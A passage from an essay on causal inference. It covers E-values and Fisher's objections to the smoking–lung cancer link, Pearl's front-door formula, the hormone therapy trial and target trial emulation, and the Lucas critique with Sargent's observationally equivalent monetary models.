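For smoking to have no effect, this expression must be at least as large as the observed relative risk, RR. Setting a equal to b and solving the resulting quadratic equation gives the E-value:

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

With RR = 9, the E-value is 9 + √72, or about 17.5. So a hidden factor equally associated with smoking and with cancer would need a ratio of about 17.5 with each to explain the whole association. If one ratio is smaller, the other must be larger. A factor 12 times as common among smokers would have to multiply the risk of cancer by 33, and one 10 times as common would have to multiply it by 81.

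Ding and VanderWeele explain that "without assumptions" means without assumptions about the hidden factors. An overseer still has to assume that the relative risk is right, because the formula doesn't correct for misdiagnosis or a biased choice of patients. To allow for sampling error, the overseer would replace RR with its lower confidence limit. The E-value is a threshold that hidden factors could exceed, not a probability. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) proposes calculating the probability that they exceed it, but the overseer must first judge how strong hidden factors are likely to be.

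In practice, people make this judgement by trying to name a confounder that could explain the association. Cornfield and colleagues wrote in 1959 that nobody had found or suggested a factor strong enough to explain the smoking data. Such factors are much easier to find for a relative risk of 1.5, which has an E-value of only 2.4, and the observational findings that randomized trials have overturned include associations far weaker than the one between smoking and lung cancer. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) has AI systems calculate E-values and suggest plausible confounders.

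### Testing the inherited trait

Fisher wrote that the higher risk of heavy smokers and the lower risk of people who had quit were "only reiteration of the main association to be explained". He had a point about the dose, because a genetic trait could produce the same death rates. Suppose every heavy smoker in the study Burney cited had the trait and nobody without it died of lung cancer. To match the death rates, 52 per cent of moderate smokers, 28 per cent of light smokers and 4 per cent of non-smokers would then need to have it. Specifying these shares turns a general suspicion about genes into a definite claim about who carries the trait.

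Fisher had more trouble explaining the lower cancer rates among people who quit. Burney reported that lung cancer was less common among people who had given up smoking, and that the decrease was greatest in those who had stopped for a decade or more. Doll and Hill could easily explain this if the damage from smoke fades or stops accumulating. Giving up cigarettes doesn't change anyone's genes, so Fisher would have had to suppose that people who quit had less of the trait to begin with, and that those who quit earliest had the least. That is possible, but he had no independent evidence for it.

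Another critic, Joseph Berkson, suggested that the non-smokers in the follow-up studies might have been unusually healthy when they joined. As Zwahlen recounts, Cornfield and colleagues pointed out that the gap between smokers and non-smokers should then have shrunk as a study went on, but it grew.

Doll and Hill's data on inhaling were awkward for them. If smoke causes lung cancer, we would expect smokers who inhale to get it more often. But 61.6 per cent of the smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, against 67.2 per cent of the smokers in the comparison group. The difference disappeared when Doll and Hill compared the cancer patients with all the other patients and allowed for age and sex, but they had expected inhaling to be more common among the cancer patients. They thought the size of the smoke particles might explain the result. Fisher wanted better data, and complained that a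 later survey of about 40,000 British doctors hadn't asked about inhaling.

He also objected that over fifty years smoking had increased much more among women than among men, while lung cancer had increased faster among men. This objection is weaker because the disease takes decades to develop. Doll and Hill had already noted that most women old enough to be at risk had never smoked or had only recently started.

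The US Surgeon General's report of 1964 concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. The most direct test of Fisher's genetic explanation came much later, from pairs of identical twins in which only one had smoked. If genes explained the whole association, both twins would run the same risk. *Lung cancer, genetic predisposition and smoking* (Hjelmborg, Korhonen and colleagues, 2016) used records of about 115,000 Nordic twins whose smoking habits were recorded before any cancer diagnosis. In identical pairs, the twin who had smoked developed lung cancer at 5.4 times the rate of the twin who never had (95 per cent confidence interval 2.1 to 14.0). In fraternal pairs, the ratio was 5.0 (3.2 to 7.9).

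Fraternal twins share only about half of the genes that vary between people. If genes caused much of the association, the ratio should have been clearly lower in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs. There is no sign of that, although the interval for identical pairs is wide. Genes still affect the risk of lung cancer. The same study estimated heritability, the share of variation in susceptibility that comes from genetic differences, at 0.37 in pairs where both twins had smoked.

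Identical twins can still differ in other ways that matter, such as one of them taking a job in a dusty workplace where everybody smoked. But the E-value for a ratio of 5.4 is 10.3, so the difference between the jobs would have to be very strongly associated with both smoking and cancer to explain the whole ratio. At the lower end of the confidence interval the E-value is 3.6, and an association of that strength is easier to imagine.

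Geneticists have found variants of the kind Fisher had in mind. *The Gap of Health Inequalities Amongst Lung Cancer Patients* mentions variants in a region of chromosome 15 that increase both nicotine dependence and susceptibility to lung cancer. If these variants raise the risk of cancer by making people smoke more, smoking is still the cause, and they don't support Fisher's argument. StatsChat (2013), a New Zealand statistics blog, reports that genetic studies found differences too small to explain the correlation between smoking and lung cancer. It also mentions experiments at Duke University in which researchers made beagles smoke, which they could not have done with teenagers.

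Family histories provide weaker evidence than the twin comparison. *Targeting lung cancer screening to individuals at greatest risk* describes a pooled analysis of more than 24,000 cases, in which people with an affected parent, sibling or child had 1.51 times the usual risk after the researchers controlled for smoking. That increase looks far too small for an inherited trait to explain smokers' higher risk, as Fisher proposed. But if he were right, most smokers would carry the trait, and comparing smokers with other smokers would hide much of its effect, a problem the twin comparison doesn't have.

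### The front-door formula

Pearl later used smoking to illustrate a way of calculating an effect even when a hidden trait influences both the action and the outcome. It requires measuring a step in between. Suppose smoking (X) causes cancer (Y) only by depositing tar in the lungs (Z), and that the hidden trait has no influence on tar except through smoking. The front-door formula is then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′)

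where x′ runs over smoking and not smoking. The formula combines two effects that the records can supply. The effect of smoking on tar is simply the difference in tar between smokers and non-smokers, because nothing hidden influences both. For the effect of tar on cancer, we compare people with and without tar separately among smokers and non-smokers, and then average the results by the back-door formula. This works because the trait is linked to tar only through smoking.

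In an invented population, half the people smoke. Tar is present in 90 per cent of smokers and 10 per cent of non-smokers, and the cancer rates are:

| | Tar | No tar |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 12% | 10% |
| Non-smokers | 4% | 2% |

In the records, 11.8 per cent of smokers and 2.2 per cent of non-smokers have cancer. Tar raises the rate by only two percentage points in either group, from 10 to 12 per cent among smokers and from 2 to 4 per cent among non-smokers. If everyone had tar, the cancer rate would be the average of 12 and 4, or 8 per cent. If nobody had it, the rate would be the average of 10 and 2, or 6 per cent. The rate would therefore be 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 6 = 7.8 per cent if everyone were made to smoke, and 6.2 per cent if everyone were stopped from smoking. On these figures, smoking causes 1.6 points of the 9.6-point gap, and Fisher would have been mostly right. If the rates had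 instead been 12 per cent with tar and 2 per cent without it, for smokers and non-smokers alike, smoking would have caused the whole gap.

The formula could have settled the dispute in either direction if its assumptions were safe, but they are doubtful. Smoke might cause cancer in ways that don't involve tar. Doll and Hill didn't know which substance was responsible, and wondered whether it was arsenic from insecticides. Tar might also share a cause with smoking. In 1950 some people blamed lung cancer on exhaust fumes, gasworks and coal fires, and Doll and Hill noted that city dwellers smoked more than country people. City air could then explain part of the link between smoking and tar, and part of the link between tar and cancer. The formula also needs enough non-smokers with tar and smokers without it to estimate all four rates.

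Two do-calculus rules are enough to derive the formula. One lets us replace an action with an observation when no back-door path connects the action to the outcome, so P(z | do(x)) becomes P(z | x), and P(y | do(z), x′) becomes P(y | z, x′). The other lets us remove an action that can't affect the variable in question. Tar in the lungs doesn't change whether someone smoked, so P(x′ | do(z)) becomes P(x′).

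*Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) gives an algorithm that finds every effect a given graph makes identifiable. When it fails, no other method can identify the effect from that graph and observational records alone. It fails for the graph Fisher had in mind, where a hidden trait influences both smoking and cancer, smoking may also affect cancer, and nobody has measured anything else. Smoking and cancer records therefore could not have established the size of the effect without further assumptions. The algorithm's completeness also doesn't guarantee that the graph is right. If an overseer doubts that tar is the only route from smoking to cancer, knowing that the algorithm handled the tar graph correctly does not resolve that doubt.

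### Adding more hidden causes

Fisher's explanation and Doll and Hill's were observationally equivalent as long as the only data were about who smoked and who got cancer. Once Fisher said that the hidden cause was genetic, comparing identical twins could distinguish the two explanations, because identical twins have the same genes. Anyone defending his explanation against the Nordic results would have to blame a cause that identical twins don't share.

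Anyone can make this move repeatedly, since some hidden factor can always be made to fit the records. If the defender names the new cause, such as an exposure at work, researchers can measure it. But if he says only that some unknown factor goes along with smoking wherever anyone looks, only an experiment could refute him. Splitting the cause into many weak ones doesn't avoid the E-value, because Ding and VanderWeele's bound applies to all the hidden factors taken together.

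The amended explanation fits the twin result perfectly, but an overseer should still count how improbable the extra cause was beforehand. Zwahlen reads the 1959 paper as an informal comparison of how probable each piece of evidence would be if smoking caused cancer and if it didn't. Suppose an overseer starts with even odds and thinks the twin result had an 80 per cent chance of occurring if smoking causes cancer. If smoking is harmless, the result requires a powerful cause that differs between identical twins and goes along with smoking. If the overseer would have given such a cause a 2 per cent chance before seeing the data, the odds are now 40 to 1 that smoking causes cancer.

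Counting causes would be a poor substitute for this calculation. Lung cancer has several causes, and an explanation that includes genes as well as smoking is better than one with smoking alone. But each new hidden cause that Fisher's side proposes has to be unusually strong and present in just the right people.

The same standard applies to Doll and Hill. Fisher used the term "special pleading" for assumptions that might or might not be true but would explain an otherwise puzzling result, and their remark about particle size was one. It should have made their case somewhat less credible until somebody checked it. It weakened their case less than Fisher's additions did his, because the effect of inhaling on where smoke settles was uncertain anyway.

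People could decide whether to smoke without waiting for odds of 40 to 1. At even odds, the death rates Burney cited imply that avoiding heavy smoking would lower a person's expected lung cancer death rate by about 80 per 100,000. Fisher himself thought it perfectly rational to give up cigarettes as insurance against a danger one couldn't assess. He objected to a publicity campaign that would frighten perhaps a hundred million smokers before anyone knew for certain that they had something to fear.

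## Hormone therapy and heart disease: what a trial settled

Nobody could run Fisher's experiment on smoking, but in the 1990s American researchers began a randomized trial of hormone therapy for menopause. Earlier studies had found less heart disease among women who took hormones, but the trial found more heart disease among women assigned to take them.

### The nurses and the trial

Hormone therapy relieves hot flushes by replacing some of the oestrogen that women's ovaries stop making at menopause. Women who still have a uterus usually take a second hormone, a progestin, because oestrogen alone can cause cancer of the womb lining. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* (Suissa, 2012) cites a 1998 analysis that pooled cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time. In that analysis, the relative risk of coronary heart disease was 0.70 for women on oestrogen alone (95 per cent confidence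 interval 0.65 to 0.75) and 0.66 for women on both hormones (0.53 to 0.84).

The best-known of these cohorts was the Nurses' Health Study, which had surveyed American nurses every two years since 1976. Grodstein, Manson and colleagues (2000), in *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention*, followed 70,533 of them after menopause and counted 1,258 heart attacks and coronary deaths. After adjustment for age, current hormone users had 0.54 times the risk of women who had never taken hormones. Some of this difference arose because users were leaner and smoked less, and adjusting for such factors raised the ratio to 0.61 (0.52 to 0.71). For users of oestrogen plus progestin it was 0.64 (0.49 to 0.85). The researchers calculated that if 100,000 women in their late fifties took hormones, there would be 55 fewer cases of heart disease and stroke each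 year. This is a claim about the effect of an intervention, but it was based on comparing women who had chosen for themselves whether to take hormones.

The Women's Health Initiative tested the claim in a randomised trial of 16,608 women aged 50 to 79. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (2002) reports the results. In the trial, 8,506 women received a daily tablet containing 0.625 mg of conjugated equine oestrogens and 2.5 mg of medroxyprogesterone acetate, a progestin, and the other 8,102 received a placebo. The trial was planned to last eight and a half years, but its monitoring board recommended stopping after an average of 5.2 years of follow-up, mainly because of breast cancer.

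Coronary heart disease occurred in 164 women on the tablet and 122 on placebo, a yearly rate of 37 versus 30 per 10,000 women. The hazard ratio, which compares event rates in two groups, was 1.29 (1.02 to 1.63). Repeated looks at the data during the trial had raised the chance of a false positive, so the investigators also reported a wider interval of 0.85 to 1.97. The evidence that the tablet harms the heart was therefore only moderate. But even the wider interval excludes a ratio of 0.64, so the trial ruled out the large benefit doctors had expected.

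Blood tests would instead have suggested a benefit. In a sample of the women, the tablet lowered LDL cholesterol by 12.7 per cent and raised HDL cholesterol by 7.3 per cent relative to placebo. Doctors generally regard both changes as good for the heart.

Current hormone users in the nurses' cohort did have fewer heart attacks, and the trial did not show that the nurses' records were wrong. Researchers now had to explain why these users had fewer heart attacks.

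### Healthier users or missing heart attacks

One explanation is that women who chose hormones were healthier to begin with. *Assessing observational studies of medical treatments* (2005) suggests that ideas about youth and femininity influence the choice and may be associated with unmeasured causes of good health. It also mentions an analysis that adjusted for socioeconomic status and came close to the trial results.

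Grodstein and colleagues anticipated this objection. All the women in their study were nurses, with medical knowledge and access to care, and the results hardly changed when the analysis was limited to women who saw a doctor regularly or to women without cardiovascular risk factors. Still, a relative risk of 0.64 has an E-value of only 2.5, compared with 17.5 for the ninefold risk from smoking. To make a true ratio of 1.29 look like 0.64, hidden factors would need a risk ratio of about 3.4 with both hormone use and heart disease. Such confounding would be strong, but it is much more believable than the confounding Fisher needed to explain away the risk from smoking.

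The stroke figures count against this explanation. Nurses who took both hormones had 1.45 times the stroke risk of women who had never taken any, and the trial gave a hazard ratio of 1.41. If users had simply been healthier, we would expect the cohort to have understated their stroke risk too.

A different explanation is that hormones cause some heart attacks soon after a woman starts them, and that the cohort studies missed these. In the first year of the trial, 43 women on the tablet and 23 on placebo had coronary events, a ratio of 1.78. The ratio fell to 1.15, 1.06 and 0.99 over the next three years, but was 2.38 in the fifth year and 0.78 after that. A formal test found no significant trend, so the trial alone doesn't establish the pattern. An earlier trial, in 2,763 women who already had heart disease, supports it. Coronary events in that trial were 52 per cent more common among hormone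 users in the first year, but *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* (2026) gives a hazard ratio of 0.99 (0.80 to 1.22) for the whole trial.

An invented example shows how early harm can look like protection. Suppose 10,000 women start hormones and 10,000 similar women don't, and 100 women in each group have fragile arteries. Without hormones, a fifth of the fragile women have a heart attack each year. Hormones raise this to 60 per cent in the first year and have no effect afterwards, so the users have 60 heart attacks that year and the non-users have 20. In the second year, the 40 fragile women remaining among the users have 8 heart attacks, and the 80 remaining among the non-users have 16. In a study that recruited women who had not had a heart attack by the start of the second year, hormones would appear to halve the risk. Over the two years, though, the users had 68 heart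 attacks and the non-users had 36.

Epidemiologists call this prevalent user bias, because the study compares people already taking a drug with people who aren't. *Point: Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference* (2015) attributes the conflict over hormones to this bias. When follow-up began, most current users in the cohorts had already passed through the risky period.

The nurses' questionnaires caused a related problem. Grodstein and colleagues classified each woman for two years by her answers at the start of that period. A nurse who reported never taking hormones, started them three months later and had a heart attack three months after that counted as a never-user. If she stayed well until the next questionnaire, she counted as a user from then on. Women recorded as having used hormones for less than a year had only nine coronary events, and a relative risk of 0.40.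 The researchers acknowledged that they had little ability to study the first few months, but thought their data practically excluded an early increase in risk as large as the one in women with heart disease.

### Emulating the trial with the nurses' records

The Women's Health Initiative had run an observational study alongside its trials. *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease* (2005) compared the two, adjusting for confounding and for how long each woman had been taking hormones. The hazard ratios became fairly similar, although some difference remained for stroke, so part of the explanation may be that hormone users were healthier. The comparison also didn't count heart attacks that occurred after a woman started hormones but before she joined the study.

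Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, went back to the Nurses' Health Study, with Grodstein and Manson among the co-authors. They treated the records as a sequence of trials, in which women had chosen their own treatment:

1. At the start of each trial, find the women who meet its entry conditions and are not already taking hormones.
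2. Put those who now begin oestrogen plus progestin in one group, the initiators, and the rest in the other.
3. Follow both groups from the same date. Keep each woman in her original group even if she later stops or starts hormones, as the investigators did in the real trial. (This is an intention-to-treat analysis.)
4. Repeat the procedure at the next date. A woman who didn't start last time can enter again.
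5. Combine the trials and adjust for recorded differences between initiators and non-initiators.

The method produced quite different numbers from the same cohort. The ratio for the first two years of the real trial comes from adding up the trial's yearly counts, and the ratio's interval is approximate.

| Comparison | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses: current users of both hormones against never-users | 0.64 | 0.49–0.85 |
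| Nurses: initiators against non-initiators, whole follow-up | 0.96 | 0.78–1.18 |
| Real trial: tablet against placebo, whole follow-up | 1.29 | 1.02–1.63 |
| Nurses: initiators against non-initiators, first two years | 1.42 | 0.92–2.20 |
| Real trial: tablet against placebo, first two years | 1.42 | 1.0–2.0 |

Over the whole follow-up, the reanalysis closed nearly three fifths of the gap between 0.64 and 1.29 on a logarithmic scale. Over the first two years it closed the gap completely, though the exact match is partly luck because the intervals are so wide. Hernán and colleagues concluded that differences in length of follow-up and time since menopause could largely explain the remaining discrepancy between their intention-to-treat results and the trial's.

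Many women stop taking hormones, so an intention-to-treat analysis can understate what the drug does to those who continue. In the real trial, 42 per cent of the women on the tablet stopped at some point, and excluding data from after women stopped taking it as prescribed raised the hazard ratio to 1.51. Hernán and colleagues adjusted for this with inverse probability weighting. If only one in four women with a certain history keeps to her original choice, each one who does counts as four, to represent herself and the three who didn't. Their hazard ratios became 1.61 (0.97 to 2.66) for the first two years and 0.98 (0.66 to 1.49) overall.

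Since the women and the records were largely the same as before, the change in results is good evidence that the original design caused much of the error. Some confounding may have remained, because the women who started hormones had still chosen to, and the adjustment covered only what the nurses had reported. Hernán and colleagues also knew the trial's answer when they planned their analysis, so their agreement with it is less impressive than a correct prediction would have been.

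Researchers now call this approach target trial emulation. Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, advise anyone analysing observational data to write down the protocol of the trial they would have liked to run. It specifies who is eligible, which treatments to compare, how people are assigned to them, when follow-up starts and ends, what outcome to measure, which causal effect to estimate and how to analyse the data. Hernán, Sauer and colleagues (2016) warn that an emulation can fail if eligibility, treatment assignment and the start of follow-up don't coincide. For example, if researchers follow women from menopause and classify those who start hormones five years later as users from the beginning, every user must have survived those five years, which makes hormones look more protective than they are.

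### Which hormones, for whom and for how long

Writing the protocol also exposes a gap in the original question. "Take hormones" could mean a tablet or a patch, oestrogen with or without progestin, a high or a low dose, starting at 51 or at 68, for one year or for ten. Let v stand for one exact version. If a policy gives version v to a share w_v of women, the probability of heart disease under that policy is

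Σ_v w_v P(y | do(v))

Two advisors could agree about the effect of every version of hormone therapy and still disagree about the effect of "hormones", because they assume different shares of each version. In the reanalysis of the nurses' data, the intention-to-treat hazard ratio was 0.84 (0.61 to 1.14) for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 (0.84 to 1.48) for the rest. Suppose these estimates are exact and both groups have the same risk without hormones. If 80 per cent of the women are within ten years of menopause, hormones lower the number of heart attacks by about 10 per cent. If only 20 per cent are, hormones raise it by about 6 per cent.

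The timing hypothesis is that hormones are safer for the heart when women start them early. The trial's participants were 63 on average. According to *Cardiovascular Risk Associated with Menopause and Menopause Hormone Therapy* (2025), most were more than ten years past menopause, and later subgroup analyses found the extra heart disease mainly in older women. But the investigators had reported in 2002 that the effect on heart disease did not vary noticeably with age. In the nurses' data, the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance (P = 0.08). It was clearer after the adjustment for stopping (P = 0.01), with ratios of 0.54 and 1.20. The interval around 0.54 runs from 0.19 to 1.51, so that estimate is weak support for prescribing hormones to protect the heart.

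The drug matters as well. The Women's Health Initiative ran a separate trial of oestrogen alone in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. *Impact of Cyclooxygenase Inhibitors in the Women's Health Initiative Hormone Trials* records that the US National Institutes of Health stopped this trial after 6.8 years because the drug raised the risk of stroke and did not protect the heart. *Randomized trial evaluation of the benefits and risks* later examined the women who had joined in their fifties, over a median of 18 years. With oestrogen alone, the hazard ratio for a combined index of heart disease, stroke, several cancers, hip fracture, blood clots in the lung and death was 0.82 (0.71 to 0.95). This result is more encouraging, but it applies to a different drug, a younger group and a much broader outcome. The estimate also relies on a statistical model that uses data from older participants.

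Neither trial tested patches, which deliver oestrogen through the skin. The Medical Republic's *MHT and survival* (2026) describes an observational study of a Danish cohort in which women who mainly used hormones absorbed through the skin had 0.85 times the death rate of women who had never used hormones (0.80 to 0.90). Like the early studies of nurses, it compares users with never-users. BMJ Group summarises a better-designed observational study from Sweden, which emulated 138 trials in 919,614 women aged 50 to 58 and compared different forms of treatment. Women who started tibolone, a synthetic hormone, had a hazard ratio of 1.52 for cardiovascular disease.

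The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to decide how far the trial's result extends. Dopico (2026), in *The HRT Boomerang*, recounts that in 2003 the agency put a boxed warning, its most severe kind, on menopausal hormone products. In November 2025 it said it would remove the statements about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from those boxes. EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026) reports that the agency approved the change for three more patches in October 2026, but kept warnings about cardiovascular disease and breast cancer elsewhere on the labels. Reiss (2026), in ynet's Hebrew-language *The Rush on Menopause Patches*, notes that the agency made the decision without an advisory committee and without presenting evidence.

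The old warning applied results from one tablet, tested in women mostly past 60, to patches that younger women use. Its critics were right that the trial did not establish that the results carry over. But it did not establish that patches are safe for the heart either, and an overseer could reasonably keep a warning until someone tests them. Using hormones for hot flushes is a separate decision. *There's new guidance on menopause symptoms like hot flashes* (Ungar, 2026) reports a growing consensus that women should get treatment for such symptoms. A woman who wants relief may reasonably accept a small risk that would make no sense for a drug meant to prevent heart disease.

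Grodstein and colleagues pointed out in 2000 that clinical trials usually can't cover many doses and regimens. For most versions of hormone therapy, we still have to choose between relying on observational evidence and extrapolating from a trial of a different version. It would help to know how often observational methods give the right answer.

### Grading observational methods against experiments

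In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde tested whether the standard statistical methods of the time could recover the result of a randomised experiment. The National Supported Work programme had randomly assigned disadvantaged workers to receive work experience and training or to go without, which gave a trustworthy estimate of its effect on earnings. LaLonde replaced the workers who had gone without with people from national surveys, then applied the methods to this new comparison. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) describes his verdict on the methods as sharply negative.

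In a version of the data that Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba later used, the experiment shows that training raised earnings by about $1,800 a year. Comparing the trainees with people in one of the national surveys instead makes training appear to lower their earnings by about $8,500 a year, because most people in the survey had much better job prospects. Dehejia and Wahba came close to the experimental figure by comparing trainees with people who had similar characteristics and past earnings. Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd then found that this result depended heavily on which trainees and variables the analysis included. *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) uses three versions of the same data to study how hidden confounding affects the estimates. Nearly four decades after LaLonde, Imbens and Xu conclude that non-experimental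 methods can sometimes reproduce an experiment's results, and that economists now have better tools for judging when they will.

Neither a single training programme nor a famous failure like hormone therapy can show how often observational studies succeed. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* analyses 29 reviews that compared drug trials with observational studies. The observational estimate was typically 0.92 times the trial estimate, but in 17.6 per cent of comparisons the two differed significantly in opposite directions. Errors can cancel out in an average, so a doctor deciding about one drug can't rely on the typical agreement.

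RCT-DUPLICATE tested target trial emulation more systematically by emulating 32 randomized drug trials in American insurance records. According to *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, the researchers used up to three databases for each trial, and chose trials that mattered to regulators and whose patients, treatments and main outcomes they could identify in the records. They included trials that were still running as well as published ones, according to *Assessing the replicability of RCTs in RWE emulations* (2025), which partly answers the worry about hindsight.

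In 2023 the project reported a correlation of 0.82 between the trial results and the emulations, with agreement on statistical significance in 75 per cent of pairs. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design the researchers could copy closely, and 0.53 for the other 16. They made this division after the main analysis, so it may exaggerate the benefit of close copying. Much of the disagreement came from three features of the trials, each of which meant that the emulation partly measured the effect of a different intervention. Some trials began treatment in hospital, where insurance records often don't show which drugs a patient receives. Some made patients stop an existing medicine on entry, which doctors would rarely do in ordinary practice. In others the drug took a long time to work, and ordinary patients tend to stop taking it sooner than trial participants.

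RCT-DUPLICATE's success may not carry over to less carefully chosen questions. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (2026) gathered 106 pairs of emulations and trials from many research groups and found only moderate agreement. Agreement was better when the emulation closely reproduced the trial's starting conditions and outcomes, and when researchers linked several sources of data. An overseer can check both before any trial results are available. It is harder to check whether the records contain the main confounders, and RCT-DUPLICATE selected its trials partly because the records were good enough to emulate them.

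## Monetary policy: one history, two models and opposite advice

A central bank's actions work partly through what people expect the bank to do next, whereas a tablet's effect on the arteries hardly depends on why the doctor prescribed it. An equation that describes people's behaviour well while the bank follows one rule may therefore fail when it adopts another. The policy regime is the rule a decision maker followed when the data were recorded, and an equation is invariant if it stays the same when the regime changes. Two advisors can fit a country's history equally well and disagree about which of their equations is invariant.

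### The Lucas critique

By the 1970s, governments were using large statistical models of the economy to forecast the next few quarters and to simulate the effects of different policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) argued that success at forecasting was no evidence that the simulations were right. He accepted that the forecasts were good and expected them to improve.

Lucas wrote a typical model as

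yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

where y is the state of the economy, x is policy and other outside influences, ε is a random shock and θ is a list of numbers estimated from past data. To evaluate a policy, economists fed a new series of x into the equation and left θ alone. But F and θ summarize the decisions of consumers, firms and workers, who act partly on what they expect x to be. If the government changes how it sets x, they have reason to change their expectations and their decisions, and then θ changes too. This argument is now known as the Lucas critique.

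His simplest example concerns consumer spending. Suppose people spend their permanent income, roughly the steady income worth as much as the income they expect. In ordinary times they can't tell whether a pay rise will last, so they judge by a weighted average of past income. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a weight of 0.6 on the past, an economist who fitted an equation to their spending would find that an extra $100 a year raises it by $43 in the first year, $66 in the second and $79 in the third. Suppose the government then announces a tax cut of $100 a year. People spend the whole $100 in the first year if they know the cut is permanent, but only about $5 if they know it will last one year. The economist's equation predicts $43 for that year in both cases.

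Firms respond to the timing of taxes in the opposite way. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much a tax credit for investment would increase firms' demand for equipment, treating any credit as permanent. A firm that expects a credit to end next year has an extra reason to buy now, because the same machine will soon cost more. In Lucas's model, the effect of switching on the credit is proportional to

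1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)

where r is the yearly cost of capital, δ is the rate at which equipment wears out, p is the chance that a credit in force continues next year, and q is the chance that an absent credit returns. Lucas took r = 0.14 and δ = 0.15. A credit that firms had never expected but now believe to be permanent has p = 1 and q = 0, which gives 0.29. One that lasts a year and then disappears for five years on average has p = 0 and q = 0.2, which gives 1.31, about 4.5 times as much. The model assumes that firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas thought that more realistic delays would reduce the ratio somewhat.

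The most politically important example was the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Suppose people expect 2 per cent inflation, and output rises half a point above trend for every point of inflation they didn't expect. In the records, years with 4 per cent inflation will have output one point above trend. If a government sees this pattern and aims for 4 per cent every year to keep output there, output will return to trend once people expect that rate, and inflation will stay at 4 per cent.

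Economists trying to test for this could make the same mistake. In *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality*, Sargent describes a test by Robert Solow and James Tobin of whether expected inflation affects unemployment. They assumed people forecast inflation using a weighted average of past inflation, with weights that add up to one, which makes sense if inflation jumps to a new level and stays there. But suppose a burst of inflation usually fades, so that next year's inflation is on average 0.3 times this year's, and people know it. Even if expected inflation has no effect, economists using this test will conclude that it has 70 per cent of the effect of unexpected inflation.

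According to Lucas, the models forecast so well despite changes in θ because forecasters had learned to work around the problem. They re-estimated their equations often, made little use of data from before 1947, and shifted an equation up or down when its recent errors ran in one direction. These repairs work as long as θ drifts slowly, but they don't show how θ would respond to a policy nobody has tried. Lucas and Sargent also argue in *After Keynesian Macroeconomics* that extrapolation is enough for an observational prediction, but an interventional claim requires knowing which parameters stay the same, however well the model fits.

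Lucas claimed little originality for the argument. In 1944 the economist Trygve Haavelmo had compared an unreliable economic relationship to the one between a car's throttle and its speed. A driver can measure that relationship precisely on a flat, dry road, but it may break down as soon as some part of the car changes. Lucas credited Jacob Marschak's 1953 essay on measurement for policy, as well as earlier work by Frank Knight, Jan Tinbergen and John Muth. He took from Muth the rational expectations hypothesis, under which people's forecasts match the true probabilities. His own contribution was to show how badly the critique affected equations that governments were then using.

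### Two equations for the same history

Sargent (1975), in *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics*, showed that the records of a single regime can't reveal which equation is invariant. A small example is enough to see why. Let y be output, measured as a percentage above or below its normal level, and let m be the money supply relative to its trend. The central bank sets money in response to last quarter's output, with some random error e:

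mₜ = g yₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Advisor B believes that money affects output only when it surprises people:

yₜ = (mₜ − expected mₜ) + 0.8yₜ₋₁ + uₜ (Model B)

where u stands for everything else that moves output. People know the bank's rule and last quarter's output, so they expect money to be g yₜ₋₁. If g has been −0.3, the surprise is mₜ + 0.3yₜ₋₁. Putting this into Model B gives

yₜ = mₜ + 0.3yₜ₋₁ + 0.8yₜ₋₁ + uₜ

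and therefore

yₜ = mₜ + 1.1yₜ₋₁ + uₜ (Model A)

Advisor A believes this last equation, in which all money affects output, whether or not people expected it. The error u is the same in both models in every quarter, so they fit past data equally well and will fit future data equally well as long as the bank keeps its rule. If output is 2 per cent below normal, the bank raises money by 0.6 on average, and both advisors predict that output will be 1.6 per cent below normal next quarter.

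They disagree about what a new rule would do. If Model A is invariant, we can substitute any rule into it and get

yₜ = (1.1 + g)yₜ₋₁ + eₜ + uₜ

Setting g to −1.1 removes all persistence, so a bad quarter no longer makes the next one bad. If Model B is invariant, people learn the new rule and expect its effects, the surprise is still just e, and

yₜ = 0.8yₜ₋₁ + eₜ + uₜ

for every value of g. When each quarter carries over a fraction ρ of the last, the variance of output is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the variance of the shocks e + u. With ρ = 0.8, that is 2.78 times.

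| Rule | Variance of output if A is invariant | Variance of output if B is invariant |
|---|---|---|
| g = −0.3 (the past) | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| g = −1.1 (strong response) | 1 | 2.78 |
| g = 0 (no response) | grows without limit | 2.78 |

So advisor A would tell the bank to respond to output nearly four times as strongly as it has, and would warn that ignoring output would be disastrous. Advisor B would say that the strength of the response makes no difference to output.

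Randomization settled the dispute about hormone therapy, but it doesn't distinguish these two models, because their predictions differ only when people know about the change of rule. The bank's random errors already amount to a small experiment every quarter, and in both models a surprise increase of one point in money raises output by one point. Even secretly adopting the new rule would mislead the overseer at first. With output 2 per cent below normal, the new rule raises money by 2.2 on average, while people still expect 0.6. Model B then predicts, as Model A does, that the surprise of 1.6 will bring output back to normal.

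Sargent's general version allows for long delays and for a bank that responds to its own past actions. The three equations become

mₜ = Σ cᵢ mₜ₋ᵢ + Σ dᵢ yₜ₋ᵢ + eₜ

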